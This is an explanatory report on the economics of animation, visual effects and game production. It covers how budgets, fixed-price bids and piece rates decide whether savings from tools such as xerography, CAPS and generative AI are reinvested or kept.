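# Generative AI and the production budgets of animation, visual effects and games

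## How commercial animation, visual effects and games are paid for and made

Commercial animation, visual effects and video games depend on large teams of artists and programmers. Animators create movement from drawings or computer models. Visual effects artists add to or alter filmed footage, from erasing a wire to building a whole city. In all three, funders usually set the budget before most of the work begins, and much of the money goes to skilled labour.

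Generative AI, meaning models that produce images, video, sound, 3D objects, text or code from a prompt or from example material, can now do part of that labour. When AI makes a task cheaper, the saving can be spent on production again, either on the same work or on further ones, which is called *reallocation* here. It can also go to profit, debt repayment or a smaller budget, which is a *retained saving*. Where the money goes depends a good deal on who sets the budget and who holds the contract when costs fall. Some people expect a more drastic change, *whole-work replacement*, in which a work made almost entirely with AI takes the place of a conventionally made one.

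### Who sets a budget, and when

A studio commits the money to shoot a film when it gives the "green light", but work on estimating costs starts well before then. In VFX Voice's *Catching a ride on the VFX vendor go round*, Kathy Chasen-Hay, senior vice president of visual effects at Skydance Productions, described listing the effects work in a script before the company had hired a director, then sending the list to four or five suppliers. Mark Russell, a veteran effects supervisor, told Cartoon Brew that producers or the studio often dictate the effects budget without regard to the number or difficulty of the shots. He said his team trims its estimate to get the green light, and once shooting starts the cost rises back to his original figure.

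A streaming company can commission a work or license one that others have financed. Netflix sorts its "original" works into three kinds, according to company slides by 杉原 (2025), in *日本コンテンツの世界へのアウトリーチと質の向上を目指す*: those it plans and makes itself, those it plans and makes with partners, and those it licenses for exclusive streaming. Netflix has a say in the budget of a series it commissions, but other investors may already have set the budget of one it licenses, and the licence fee is part of their income. Anime Corner's *Netflix Paid Anime Production Company IG Port $24.3 Million in FY2024* reports that Netflix paid IG Port, a Japanese animation group, ¥3.57 billion in the year to May 2025. Of that, ¥1.53 billion fell under the group's copyright business, which includes streaming licences.

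Most Japanese animated series (anime) are instead funded by a production committee, a group of companies that pool money for one title and typically include a publisher, a television station and a film company. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the country's competition regulator, described the system in *アニメの制作現場におけるクリエイターの取引環境に係る実態調査について* (2025), a survey answered by 130 studios and 165 freelancers. The committee licenses the original story, buys the broadcast slot and pays a production fee to a lead studio, which hires subcontractors and freelancers. The member that manages each right, such as streaming, merchandise or overseas sales, collects the income from it and deducts a commission before the committee shares out the rest.

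The companies on the committee advance money to the studio because they will sell the title, and the main income arrives only once it is finished (竹澤, 赤壁 and colleagues, 2025, *日本アニメ制作会社の制作費資金調達におけるキャッシュフローのリスク分散化*). They also take most of the profit when a title succeeds. Members usually divide profits in proportion to what they invested, according to Anime Corner's *MAPPA CEO Opens Up on Past Fears of Going Bankrupt*, which gives the example of the film *In This Corner of the World*. The film cost ¥250 million to produce and took more than ¥3 billion in Japanese cinemas, but the studio, MAPPA, received one of the smallest returns because it was among the smallest investors.

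However, the fee is often not in writing when work starts. Only about 15% of lead studios told the Fair Trade Commission that written terms usually came with the order, while 45% said they usually came after work had started. One committee described setting a minimum fee at the outset and leaving room to go higher. Once a studio has signed, it has limited protection against rising costs. In *アニメショーン制作の「持続可能性」を支える基盤整備*, 和田, head of the studios Production I.G and Wit Studio, said that productions now routinely take two to five years, that the contract budget cannot absorb inflation over that time, and that studios take the loss. He proposes a standard reserve of 10% of the total budget.

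Publishers approve the budget for a large game years before its release. *AAA games*, which have the industry's largest budgets, are usually made by hundreds of people. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Activision Final Report* (2023), which drew on evidence from across the industry for its review of Microsoft's purchase of the publisher Activision, put their development at about three to five years. One publisher reported up to eight when the plan changed midway. Small studios combine funding from several sources. The French studio Sandfall Interactive drew on private investors and grants for *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, Game World Observer reported, while its publisher paid for the Hollywood voice cast.

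All these backers base their spending on what they expect a project to earn. *Anime Insiders Share How Much Producing a Season Costs* (Stimson, 2015) stated that an anime budget has to match expected earnings, but that most series did not recover their cost and the industry depended on a few hits. According to Nao Hirasawa, who runs the anime production company ARCH, a cheap series can earn its money back in Japan alone and so can be odd, while an expensive one, with money from a streaming service or a game company, has to please a worldwide audience (interview summarised in Anime Corner's *The Costs of Anime*). In games, expected earnings favour sequels, since only two of the twenty best-selling games in the United States in 2020 were new properties, according to an analyst report that the CMA cited.

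Forecasts can be wrong. Automaton's *Kadokawa reports significant loss in anime business in the past quarter* (2026) reported that Kadokawa's anime revenue grew 27% between April and June 2026, while the division that includes anime lost ¥660 million, mainly because production costs had risen. But expected income sets the upper limit on a budget, and a cheaper way of drawing backgrounds does not lower that limit unless someone decides to spend less.

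### The three pipelines

A *pipeline* is the series of stages a film, episode or game passes through, with each stage building on the output of the last. In drawn animation, a script becomes a storyboard, then designs and layouts. Animators draw the *key frames*, the drawings or poses that define a movement, and an animation director corrects them. Other artists draw the *in-betweens*, the frames between the key frames. Colouring comes next, then compositing, which lays the characters over painted backgrounds, and finally editing and sound. Some years ago, Otaku USA quoted a producer at the studio Trigger who counted 200 to 300 people on a single episode.

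Spending varies widely across those stages. Fuzi (2023), in *Japan*, relayed a breakdown from the business magazine *Weekly Toyo Keizai* for an ordinary 24-minute episode costing ¥31.2 million. The breakdown is second-hand and roughly translated, but its figures add up. Layouts and what are almost certainly the key frames together take ¥6 million, or 19% of the total, by far the largest item. Animation direction takes another 10% and colouring 3%. In-betweens, which sound like the most mechanical stage, take only ¥1.2 million, under 4%, so a tool that drew them all for free would barely reduce the cost of the episode. Freelancers told the Fair Trade Commission that an in-between pays about ¥200 to ¥250, and at that rate ¥1.2 million buys roughly 5,000 to 6,000 drawings.

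Computer animation replaces most of the drawing with models that artists build once and then pose, light and film with a virtual camera. The Latvian feature *Flow* shows how small such a pipeline can be. CineD's *The making of Flow* described the director, Gints Zilbalodis, making a crude moving draft of a scene, called previsualisation, and passing it to a set-dressing team that added plants, buildings and props. The film is about a flood, and two artists handled the water. Belgian and French partners joined for character animation and sound.

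Visual effects work starts from footage someone else filmed, and its unit is the *shot*, one continuous piece of screen footage. Artists reconstruct the camera's movement so that digital objects stay in place in the scene (matchmoving), trace figures frame by frame to separate them from the background (rotoscoping), build and animate whatever is missing, and composite the layers into one picture. Suppliers price these tasks in artist hours. *VFX Budget Breakdown in 2026*, a blog post by Vitrina, a company that matches productions with suppliers, puts labour at 60–70% of an effects budget. The rest goes on rendering, software and infrastructure. This is the only figure on hand for labour's share, and it is plausible but thinly supported.

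A game needs *assets*, which are reusable components such as a character model, a texture or a sound. Designers and programmers use these to build an interactive game, and testers look for faults. After release, the team may keep adding content so that people continue to play. Publishers rarely itemise these costs, but the CMA's evidence suggests that much of the labour goes into producing the volume of content required. More than 2,000 full-time staff worked on *Call of Duty* in 2021. Activision said that each yearly instalment needed almost one and a half lead studios, and that a $100 million game typically involved about 15 outside partners.

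Generative AI can be used at nearly every one of these stages. Image models make concept art, backgrounds and textures. Video models make whole shots or alter part of an existing one, and related tools fill in frames between two drawings. Other models produce voices, music, 3D objects, draft dialogue and program code. Some of this output reaches the audience, while some, such as a mock-up or a test script, only helps the team decide what to make. Either way, the next person in the pipeline needs it in a particular form. A background has to match the last shot, an animator has to be able to pose a 3D model, and code has to run without crashing the game.

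### What works cost

Published budgets are hard to compare because they cover different things. The Irish Times' *Oscar winner Gints Zilbalodis* (2025) gave the production cost of *Flow* as €3.5 million and that of Pixar's *Inside Out 2* as $200 million. The Pixar figure excludes the film's Oscar campaign, which cost many millions more. European animated features usually cost €8 million to €12 million, according to Latvia.eu, so *Flow* was cheap even by European standards. The AAA figure below, from a 2021 industry report that the CMA cited, covers only development.

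| Work | Budget | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inside Out 2*, large studio feature | $200 million | Production; awards campaign extra | The Irish Times |
| *Flow*, low-budget feature | €3.5 million | Production by about 40 people | The Irish Times |
| Ordinary anime episode, 2023 | ¥31.2 million (about $224,000) | Production and studio overheads; no line for advertising or airtime | Fuzi |
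| AAA game approved about 2021 | $200 million or more | Development; marketing extra | CMA |
| *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, small independent game | Under $10 million | Development; excludes the star actors' fees and probably marketing and the publisher's costs | Game World Observer |

Budgets vary widely within each category. Hirasawa put television anime at anywhere from ¥18 million to nearly ¥300 million an episode, though Anime Corner regarded ¥100 million as a more usual upper bound. One publisher told the CMA that a single AAA game might take $90 million to $180 million to develop and another $50 million to $150 million to market, and that one of its major franchises had reached $660 million in development and almost $550 million in marketing. Marketing on that scale limits how much AI can reduce the total, since producing art more cheaply doesn't lower advertising costs. Marketing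 also inflates some well-known budget figures. Vitrina's *Animation Production Budget Per Episode* noted that the $14 million an episode often quoted for the series *Arcane* combines production with marketing, and a co-founder of Riot Games, the company behind it, said the creative spending was significantly lower.

### Fixed-price bids, and who gains when costs fall

Film studios buy most effects work from outside suppliers, commonly through a *fixed-price bid*, in which the supplier agrees a price in advance and bears most of the cost of overruns. As Russell described the process to Cartoon Brew, the production side estimates the effects from the script and sorts the shots into easy, medium and hard. Suppliers receive a package with script pages and artwork, estimate the artist hours for each shot and return a price. The winning supplier signs a contract. When the real footage arrives,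 the two sides review the price because the shots have changed. Russell had never worked on a project that ended exactly as bid.

In the idealized account in Govaere's *VFX Has Grown Up. The Business Model Has Not*, a change order adjusts the price whenever the client changes the work. Suppliers try to hold clients to this. Duncan McWilliam of Outpost VFX said in VFX Voice's *Doing the bidding of visual effects* that his company attaches its assumptions to the contract. Extra months of work can still go unpaid. In an interview for the documentary *Life After Pi*, quoted by Barkan, Prashant Buyyala described the studio's view as having paid "X dollars for X shots". Some suppliers also deliberately bid below cost to win a client.

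The same contract works in the supplier's favour when costs fall. In an invented example, a supplier bids $1 million for 100 shots and expects to spend $950,000. If a new tool then cuts its costs by $100,000, its profit triples to $150,000 and the film studio saves nothing. By the next film, rivals have the tool too. Any of them can bid $900,000 and still make $50,000, so the saving passes to the film studio, which can keep the $100,000 or spend it on about eleven more shots. How fast this happens depends on competition. VFX Voice's *VFX marketing and production strategies in an era of high pressure* called the effects market "fiercely competitive and price-driven", so suppliers there are unlikely to keep a saving for long.

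Anime studios may keep more of any savings, because some have more bargaining power. In the Fair Trade Commission's survey, 43% of lead studios said their fee usually fell within a limit set by the client, but the same share usually agreed a fee based on costs they had put forward themselves. One trade body complained that studios' costs are opaque and that a studio pressed for details will take another job. Such a studio could cut its costs without the production committee knowing. Many studios, though, would first have to cover losses. Of the lead studios that could state a result, 56% had lost money in the latest year on production fees alone, and 37% still lost money after counting royalties and similar income. More than four in five had faced extra costs in the past five years, and about 41% of those said they usually received either nothing towards them or a part payment they found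 inadequate. In June 2026 the Commission and the Cabinet Office issued guidelines on how competition and subcontracting law applies to such dealings, as reported in MLex's *Japan sets out film, anime guidelines on creator contracting practices* (2026).

A game publisher that employs its own artists pays them salaries, so it has no bid to renegotiate when AI speeds up their work. If AI saves an artist a week, the publisher still pays for that week. It saves money only if it buys less work from outside, finishes sooner or employs fewer people. Otherwise, the artist spends the extra week working on the game.

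## How a fixed budget sets quality and labour

Once a studio has settled its budget, it can work out how many hours of labour it can afford by subtracting all other costs and dividing what remains by the hourly rate of pay. In the invented $1 million effects bid from earlier, if 65% goes on labour, in line with Vitrina's estimate, and an artist costs $65 an hour, the supplier can afford 10,000 hours, an average of 100 for each of the 100 shots.

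A supplier would divide those hours unevenly. It might give 400 to each of ten hard shots, 120 to each of thirty medium ones and 40 to each of sixty easy ones. If the director then wants another hard shot, cutting ten easy ones would free the 400 hours. The supplier can also simplify the new shot, for instance by keeping a creature in shadow or showing it for two seconds instead of five. The people in charge deliberately let quality vary, putting the hours where they expect the audience to look.

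### The arithmetic of an anime episode

Television anime works the same way, except that studios count drawings. According to Toei Animation's *World-class ability to plan and produce*, an episode takes 3,000 to 4,500 drawings on average. At 24 frames a second, a 24-minute episode has 34,560 frames, so each drawing stays on screen for an average of about 8 to 12 frames.

The number of shots, which anime studios call cuts, varies. One drawing for the second episode of the 1963 series *Astro Boy* bears the cut number 354, according to Animétudes' *The History of Mushi Pro* (2023), a history of the studio that made the series. If an episode has 350 shots, the average shot lasts about four seconds and gets at most 13 drawings. A director who gives 100 drawings to each of 20 action shots has fewer than eight for each of the other 330, which is enough for a character to stand still and talk.

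Doubling the number of drawings would add little to an episode's budget, because in-betweens are cheap. Another 4,500 would cost about ¥1 million at ¥225 each, the middle of the range that freelancers gave the Japan Fair Trade Commission. That is about 3% of the budget of the ordinary episode in Fuzi's breakdown, and colouring them would add about 3% more.

That spending only makes the movement between the same poses smoother. If the director wants more acting or fighting, key animators have to draw new poses and animation directors have to correct them. Doubling those two items as well brings the extra cost to about ¥11 million an episode, or 35%, and roughly ¥130 million over a 12-episode season.

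In-betweens are cheap partly because artists earn a set rate per drawing, however long it takes. An in-betweener can finish up to 20 in an 11-hour day, according to older figures from the broadcaster NHK, reported by Kotaku Australia. At that speed, 4,500 drawings take 225 working days, and an artist on ¥225 a drawing earns about ¥410 an hour. *Is it Really Impossible to Make a Living as an Animator* gives Tokyo's 2025 minimum wage as ¥1,226 an hour. Paying the minimum wage would triple the cost of the 4,500 drawings to about ¥3 million.

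### Hanna-Barbera's cheaper cartoons

*Limited animation* saves money by holding poses, reusing material and using fewer drawings. William Hanna and Joseph Barbera turned to it in 1957, after the film studio MGM closed the department where they had made *Tom and Jerry* shorts for cinemas. Those shorts had cost $45,000 to $60,000 each, Barbera recalled in a 1993 interview excerpted in Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes #267* (2016). The television company Screen Gems offered them $3,000 for a five-minute cartoon (*Hanna-Barbera Cartoons, Inc.* gives $2,700), less than a tenth of their earlier budget.

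It is less certain how far they cut the number of drawings. In 1993 Barbera said a five-minute *Tom and Jerry* took 23,000 to 28,000 drawings and a television cartoon could manage with 1,800 to 2,300. But five minutes of film has only 7,200 frames, so the larger figure must include more than finished pictures, perhaps rough sketches and separate drawings for each character. In 1972 he had said a *Tom and Jerry* took nearly 5,000 drawings and television work took two or three per foot of film, as Cartoon Research also recorded. A foot of film lasts two-thirds of a second, so on the 1972 figures the partners went from about 12 drawings a second to between 3 and 4.5. The budget fell by much more than that, so they must also have made each drawing more cheaply.

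Fred Seibert, a former president of Hanna-Barbera, and his colleague Bill Burnett described some of the studio's labour-saving methods in Animation World Network's *Unlimited Imagination*. Artists gave characters a separate muzzle, so a line of dialogue needed new drawings only of the mouth. They designed backgrounds to work in several scenes. The fourth episode of *Ruff and Reddy*, the company's first series, opens with a recap that reuses about 32 seconds of animation, according to Yowp (2025), a blogger who studies these cartoons frame by frame. That is about a tenth of a five-minute cartoon. In another early cartoon, a gangster's car slides along on wheels that never turn, past a background that repeats every 32 frames. Yet even on these budgets the studio could afford full movement now and then. Yowp (2018) found a scene in which Boo Boo, Yogi Bear's small companion, changes in every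 drawing.

Critics accused Hanna and Barbera of lowering the quality of cartoons. Seibert and Burnett replied that without limited animation there would have been no cartoons. They are not neutral, but Barbera's account supports them. He said an MGM executive had noticed that reissuing old *Tom and Jerry* shorts did as well as making new ones, so the two partners probably had to make cartoons cheaply or not make them at all.

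### Astro Boy

Osamu Tezuka, Japan's best-known comics artist, sold his studio Mushi Production's weekly half-hour series *Astro Boy* for less than it cost to make. The broadcaster and the sponsor offered ¥1.2 million an episode. According to Animétudes, Tezuka agreed to ¥550,000, roughly the price of a live-action drama episode, partly because he hoped the low price would keep other studios out of the market. The first episode cost ¥1.3 million, the second ¥900,000, and later ones ¥1 million to ¥2 million. *The Reciprocal Actions of the Film Works of Osamu Tezuka and Television* (Kaczorowski, 2010) gives ¥550,000 as the average cost of an episode, but this was the selling price.

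Mushi covered the gap with other income. It had kept the copyright, so it earned money from merchandise, and the American company NBC Enterprises bought 52 episodes at ¥3 million each. Tezuka also put in earnings from his comics. A former member of the sales department said decades later that he and two colleagues had secretly obtained another ¥1 million an episode from the sponsor, though his account is the only source for this. The fee therefore did not limit what Mushi spent, as Tezuka was betting on everything the character might earn.

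Animétudes makes a good case against "Tezuka's curse", the common view that Tezuka's low price is to blame for anime's poor budgets and pay ever since. The buyers raised the fee within months, and Mushi later sold *Jungle Taitei* (*Kimba the White Lion* in English) for about ¥5 million an episode, twice its budget. Mushi also paid well. Two artists who had earned roughly ¥8,000 to ¥10,000 a month at the film studio Toei started at Mushi on about ¥20,000.

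According to Kurosawa (2004), Tezuka said in a lecture that a 24-minute Disney-style programme would need 17,000 drawings and that he had managed with 1,200. He used one drawing for a two-second close-up where Disney would have used 24. He slid the background to make a character seem to move. The table compares his figures with Barbera's from 1972 and with Toei's present average.

| Production | Drawings | Drawings per second | Source |
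|---|---|---|---|
| *Tom and Jerry* cinema short, about 7 minutes | Nearly 5,000 | 12 | Cartoon Research |
| Hanna-Barbera television cartoon | 2–3 per foot of film | 3–4.5 | Cartoon Research |
| Disney-style programme, 24 minutes | 17,000 | 12 | Kurosawa |
| *Astro Boy*, 24 minutes | 1,200 | Under 1 | Kurosawa |
| Toei television episode, assumed 24 minutes | 3,000–4,500 | 2–3 | Toei Animation |

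Tezuka's figure of 1,200 drawings is probably too low for many episodes. Animétudes reviewed 70 episodes and found that moving characters usually got a new drawing every second frame, with the most movement in the episodes Tezuka directed himself. He used so many drawings on the first episode that his staff improvised many of the show's economies to compensate. They also filed and numbered old drawings for reuse. By the last year of production they were reusing whole sequences, and episode 138 contains material from nine earlier episodes.

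### When an economy becomes a style

Some of these labour-saving techniques suited the story. When Astro Boy first wakes, the animators hold some drawings for as long as ten frames, which makes the new robot look stiff and unsure of its body. Mushi's directors had characters jump from one extreme pose to the next without a transition, and relied on framing, camera movement and sound to carry a scene.

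There is better evidence that this was partly a matter of taste. While making the first episode, the same small staff were finishing *Tales of a Street Corner*, an art film with no broadcaster's fee or weekly deadline. According to Animétudes, its people and animals move smoothly, while the posters on the street's walls sometimes get only two or three new drawings a second. The animators chose limited movement because it suited the posters.

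Audiences were ready for it too. Kurosawa pointed out that Japanese children already knew *kamishibai*, street storytelling with a series of painted cards. But animators disagreed about the result. Yasuo Otsuka and Hayao Miyazaki defended an older ideal of the cartoon film as entertainment that crosses borders, while two of Tezuka's former colleagues argued that television anime had its own artistic merits (Animétudes sets out both sides). Thrift and style are hard to separate in a scene like Astro Boy's awakening, because the held drawings are both cheap and expressive.

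### Games and card art

A game studio that runs short of money can drop a level, a character or a whole mode of play. It can reuse assets, putting the same tree or doorway in many places, much as Mushi reused its drawings. It can also buy art from outside suppliers. But savings are harder to hide in a game than in a film, because a film-maker knows which side of a building the camera will see, while a player may walk round to the back. Studios can still spend more on whatever stays in view, such as the main character.

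Art is one cost among many in a large game, so it is hard to see what extra spending on it buys. Trading-card games are simpler. In the LessWrong forum post *AI art isn't "about to shake things up". It's already here*, Davis_Kingsley (2022) estimated that one card illustration costs $200 to $1,000 and that a set has 100 or more. At those prices, a publisher spends at least $20,000 on art for each new set. Davis_Kingsley had helped to test and develop such games but was not a professional designer.

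One reply estimated that an illustration takes an artist 5 to 20 hours, which works out at about $40 to $50 an hour if the cheapest pictures are also the quickest. A publisher could pay $1,000 each for the ten cards it expects players to notice most and $200 each for the other 90, for a total of $28,000, against $100,000 for the best art throughout. Even the cheaper art has to meet a minimum standard, because every picture must fit the set. Another reply noted that the art descriptions for *Magic: The Gathering* imply details such as a faction's colours and emblem. Davis_Kingsley added that many companies buy from artists in Eastern Europe or Asia and accept the risk of language and time-zone problems.

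### Piece rates, overtime and the loss of junior animators

When an anime studio pays by the drawing, it knows its costs in advance, but the artist earns less per hour when a drawing takes longer. The rate has risen little in twenty years. A survey of 83 animators, reported in AnimeNation's *New Statistics on Working Conditions of Japanese Animators Uncovered*, found an average of ¥186.9 a drawing. JAniCA's *アニメーション制作者実態調査2026* (2026), the latest survey by an association of Japanese animators and directors, dates that survey to 2005. The top rate that freelancers quoted in 2025 is only about a third higher than that average.

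Overseas subcontracting helps keep the rate down. JAniCA reported in 2015 that in-betweeners earned about ¥1.1 million a year, and blamed per-drawing contracts and cheap labour in neighbouring Asian countries (Anime News Network, 2015). Subcontractors in Japan have little power over prices. In the Japan Fair Trade Commission's survey, 58% of them said they usually agreed a fee within a limit set by the client. One complained that clients now expect better work for much the same unit price.

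Pay has improved since 2015. In-betweeners averaged ¥2.63 million in JAniCA's 2023 survey, according to *Labor Challenges in Japan's Anime Industry*, and ¥2.28 million in its late 2025 survey. The difference may not reflect a real drop in pay, because JAniCA ran the surveys under different conditions. Average working time across the industry fell from 263 hours a month in the 2015 report to 191, still well above the 160 hours JAniCA treats as normal. Another group's 2023–24 survey found an average of 219 hours, Cartoon Brew reported.

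The first years are the hardest financially. Anime workers aged 20 to 24 earned ¥2.0 million on average in the latest survey, compared with ¥2.67 million for their age group across the private sector. By their early forties they earned ¥5.96 million, above the national figure of ¥5.01 million. But the survey doesn't cover people who have left the industry, so the later figures make the career look better than it is for someone starting out.

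It is uncertain how many new animators leave. Otaku USA stated that most drop out within one or two years, but gave no source. Hiroki Yoshioka, president of the studio ENGI, told Eisenbeis and Macdonald that companies invest in new recruits for an average of five years and that fewer than half become a valuable asset. Some of the difficulty in training beginners comes from how broadcasters now order series. Widad Noureddine, a producer at Studio Massket, said a beginner on a 12-episode show might work on only two to four episodes before it ends. She said the long series of the 1980s and 1990s gave people time to learn.

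Larger studios have responded by hiring graduates on salaries, typically ¥200,000 to ¥240,000 a month. This gives beginners a steadier income, but the studio must pay them even when there is nothing to draw, unlike animators paid by the drawing, so it needs another project immediately. Mushi had the same problem by late 1964, when it had to take on more series to pay its 230 employees. Production fees leave little to cover a gap between projects. Junji Murata, president of the studio MAHO FILM, said that over 90% of the fee goes on production itself and that the fee does not cover a studio's operating expenses.

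### Cheap successes and expensive failures

A small budget does not rule out high quality. *Flow* won the 2025 Academy Award for best animated feature over films including *Inside Out 2*, which cost more than fifty times as much. The director of *Flow* chose a story that suited the budget, with no dialogue and no human characters, so its makers had no speech to animate and could spend their hours on animals and water. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, another low-budget work, won Game of the Year at the 2025 Game Awards.

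Expensive productions also fail. Disney's *Mars Needs Moms* (2011) cost about $150 million and earned about $39 million in cinemas. Sony withdrew the online shooter *Concord* in 2024, two weeks after releasing it, and refunded the buyers.

A few famous cases are not enough to estimate how often low-budget films succeed, however, because people remember the one that won an Oscar and forget the many that found no audience. The answer also depends on what counts as success. *Inside Out 2* earned about $1.7 billion in cinemas, many times what *Flow* did. Its large budget paid for spectacle and polish that *Flow* did not attempt and that a great many people bought tickets to see.

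Some of what audiences value costs very little. In Fuzi's breakdown, the script costs ¥250,000, less than 1% of the episode's budget and about the price of 1,100 in-betweens. *Strong Manga Originals Have Powered Anime's Global Rise* (2026) credits the popularity of early television anime to its stories and characters, since low budgets and a lack of staff had left the animation poor. The first episode of *Astro Boy* drew 27.4% of viewers. The most popular episode drew 40.7% and had an original script by the science-fiction novelist Aritsune Toyota, though Animétudes also praises the episode's animation. Doubling a writer's fee would add little to the budget, but it wouldn't make the script twice as good.

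Skilled people are also scarce, and studios cannot get more of them quickly by spending more. Murata said an animator needs ten years to become fully competent. The A.V. Club's *Despite critical and financial success, 2025 continued the anime industry's "profitless boom"* reports that finding enough key animators is often a major bottleneck. Kidscreen's *Labor shortages are hampering the anime industry's growth* (2025) reports that the research firm Teikoku Databank found rising costs and a labour shortage were the anime industry's greatest challenges, even as industry revenue reached a record.

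When many producers raise their budgets at once, they bid for the same people. Of the lead studios in the Japan Fair Trade Commission's survey, 87% said production fees had risen over the past ten years, and one production committee said they had more than doubled. Some studios said their wage bills had risen faster than the fees. A budget limits how many hours of work a studio can buy, and the same budget buys fewer hours when wages rise. What the studio makes in those hours depends on who is available and what they choose to make.

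## Where the savings from earlier production tools went

Some earlier labour-saving tools made a whole department's work much cheaper. The best-documented cases come from Disney, which replaced hand inking around 1960 and hand painting around 1990. It kept much of the first saving and spent most of the second on richer films.

### Xerography and the inkers

Until the late 1950s, inkers had to trace animators' pencil drawings onto sheets of clear plastic called cels, and painters then turned the cels over and coloured between the lines. *Quick--Like a Bunny!* (Thompson, 2014) reports that studios gave this work almost entirely to women, who produced 8 to 10 cels an hour for the lowest pay in the industry. At nine an hour, tracing 100,000 cels would take one person about 11,000 hours, or more than five years.

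Disney's *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) was especially laborious to make. In an interview published in Korkis's *In Her Own Words* (2019), Phyllis Craig of the ink and paint department recalled using about 16 colours of ink for the film's two kings. The film cost $6 million, twice as much as Disney's animated features earlier in the decade, and took only $5.3 million in its first release, according to the Walt Disney Family Museum's *The Making and Impact of One Hundred and One Dalmatians*. Disney then cut its animation staff heavily. A contributor to The Animation Guild's *President Emeritus Sito Speaks*, whose father worked in animation, put the cut at 70% and said that Hanna-Barbera hired many of those who left.

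For *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961), Disney used xerography, copying the animators' drawings straight onto cels with a modified Xerox camera, which removed most of the hand tracing. It also made crowds of dogs practical, because animators could draw a few puppies and repeat them with staggered timing, as the historian Charles Solomon explained in Smithsonian magazine's *How ‘One Hundred and One Dalmatians’ Saved Disney*.

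Chuck Jones, a Warner Bros. animator, said Disney made *101 Dalmatians* for about half of what it would have cost to animate all the dogs and spots, according to Laughing Place's *"101 Dalmatians" 60 Years Later*. But he was an outsider, and he was comparing the film with a version that Disney would probably never have made. Estimates usually put the film's actual budget at $3.6 million to $4 million, at least a third less than *Sleeping Beauty*'s but more than those of the earlier features. Xerography was only part of the reason for the lower budget. The film also had plainer backgrounds, and Bill Peet developed the story almost alone, whereas Disney had once used dozens of writers.

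Craig said Disney laid off all but two or three of the inkers. It then offered them work on the Xerox crew or, if they had painted before, a return to painting. A few moved to the company's theme-park design arm. D23's *Ink and Paint, Walt Disney Studios*, an official Disney account, focuses more on the inkers the company kept, retrained or moved, but it also describes a department smaller than in earlier years, when it had 200 or more artists.

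Disney used much of this saving to reduce the budget, at a time when it was considering closing the animation studio. *Dalmatians* took in $14 million and the studio stayed open, so xerography probably helped to protect the other jobs there, although the inkers lost theirs. It also made the drawing coarser. Walt Disney disliked the black, uneven lines, but the animators were pleased to see their own drawings on screen. The company kept using xerography for almost 30 years.

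### Digital ink and paint

In 1986 Disney hired Pixar, then a young computer graphics company, to help it replace cels with software called CAPS. Animators still drew on paper, but other staff scanned the drawings, coloured them on screen and combined them with the backgrounds. *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) was the first feature made entirely with CAPS. According to Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital*, David Wolf of the CAPS team said the aim was to give artists back the tools they had decades earlier and to slow the rise in costs.

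People disagree about whether Disney's Computer Animation Production System (CAPS) saved money. A Disney member of the team that developed it said that artists thought of new things to do with the system, and that films cost about as much as before. *The Arrival of Computer Animation* (2015) states that CAPS made films considerably cheaper, and Smithsonian magazine also credits it with savings. None of these sources gives a breakdown of a film's budget. They could all be right if CAPS made a given shot cheaper and directors then asked for more elaborate shots.

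The films support that explanation. The figures below come from a 1994 magazine article by Barbara Robertson, which Ong (1995) reposted in *Some info on Disney's CAPS system*. A multiplane shot moves several layers of artwork separately to give a sense of depth.

| Feature | Before CAPS | With CAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplane shots | 3 in *The Little Mermaid* | Hundreds in *The Lion King* |
| Layers in a multiplane shot | Up to 7 | 50 to 100 in some scenes |
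| Colour palettes | About 9 per film | Up to one per scene |
| Inking | Only the most important characters | 10 to 12 inks on some characters |

Some of these improvements took little extra labour. An artist could blur the grass in front of a lion by adding an instruction to the computer. Other improvements took more work, such as softening the colour on characters' cheeks and noses, which one manager called "an extra step". Peter Schneider, the president of Disney Feature Animation, said that artists with challenging tools "just keep pushing until someone says 'stop'", and that Disney rarely said it.

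Disney therefore seems to have reallocated most of what it saved with CAPS, although it had kept much of the saving from xerography, which automated work in the same department. The most likely reason is that the company's circumstances had changed. Around 1960 it had just lost money on an expensive feature, whereas in the late 1980s new managers wanted to rebuild animation, and *Beauty and the Beast* and *Aladdin* soon made large profits.

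This spending did not save the cel painters' jobs. Cartoon Brew's *Disney's Quartet Of Remaining Ink And Paint Artists* reports that Disney had effectively ended traditional cel painting by the 1990s and that four ink and paint artists remain. Some painters learned the new system, including Carmen Sanderson, who had joined Disney in 1945 and showed Robertson how she coloured on screen. In American television, the main cause of the losses was sending work overseas, not computers. Several years before Disney had CAPS, studios defeated a 1982 strike and then sent nearly all ink and paint work abroad, according to The Animation Guild's *The "Runaway Wars," 1979-1982*.

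### Rendering and Blinn's law

In computer animation, rendering is the calculation that turns models, lights and a camera position into a finished picture. Computers have become much faster, yet a frame of a major film still takes hours. Jim Blinn, a computer graphics researcher, observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." The textbook *Physically Based Rendering* calls this Blinn's law and explains it as a limit on computation. The longest average time a studio can spend on a frame is the number of computers multiplied by the hours before the deadline, divided by the number of frames.

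Pixar rendered the 114,000 frames of *Toy Story* (1995) on 117 workstations, according to TechRadar's *25 years of magic*. VFX Voice gives an average of seven hours a frame. If each workstation handled one frame at a time, the film would take about 284 days. With computers ten times as fast, Pixar could finish in 28 days, or take the same 284 days and do ten times as much calculation for every frame. Studios usually choose the extra calculation, which is why rendering times stay about the same as computers get faster, a pattern known as Blinn's law.

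Later render times fit the law only roughly. *Pixar*, a forum post (M V, 2010), relayed a figure from Pixar's website of six hours a frame, with some frames taking 90 hours. In another comparison, a frame took two hours for *Toy Story* and 15 for *Cars* (2006), despite a 300-fold increase in computing power. TechRadar's figure for *Toy Story* is "up to 30 hours", so these conflicting figures cannot show a precise trend. But all the averages are in hours, and the later frames would have taken far longer than the earlier ones on the same computers.

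The extra calculation made lighting more realistic. When Pixar introduced its RenderMan software in 1988, following the paths of individual light rays took too much computation, so the software imitated reflections with simpler methods, according to Pixar's *The Evolution of RenderMan*. Faster computers later made the more accurate method practical. They can also save artists' time. In VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology*, Pixar staff described previews that render nine times faster, which let artists see changes almost immediately. An artist who waits less can finish sooner or try more versions.

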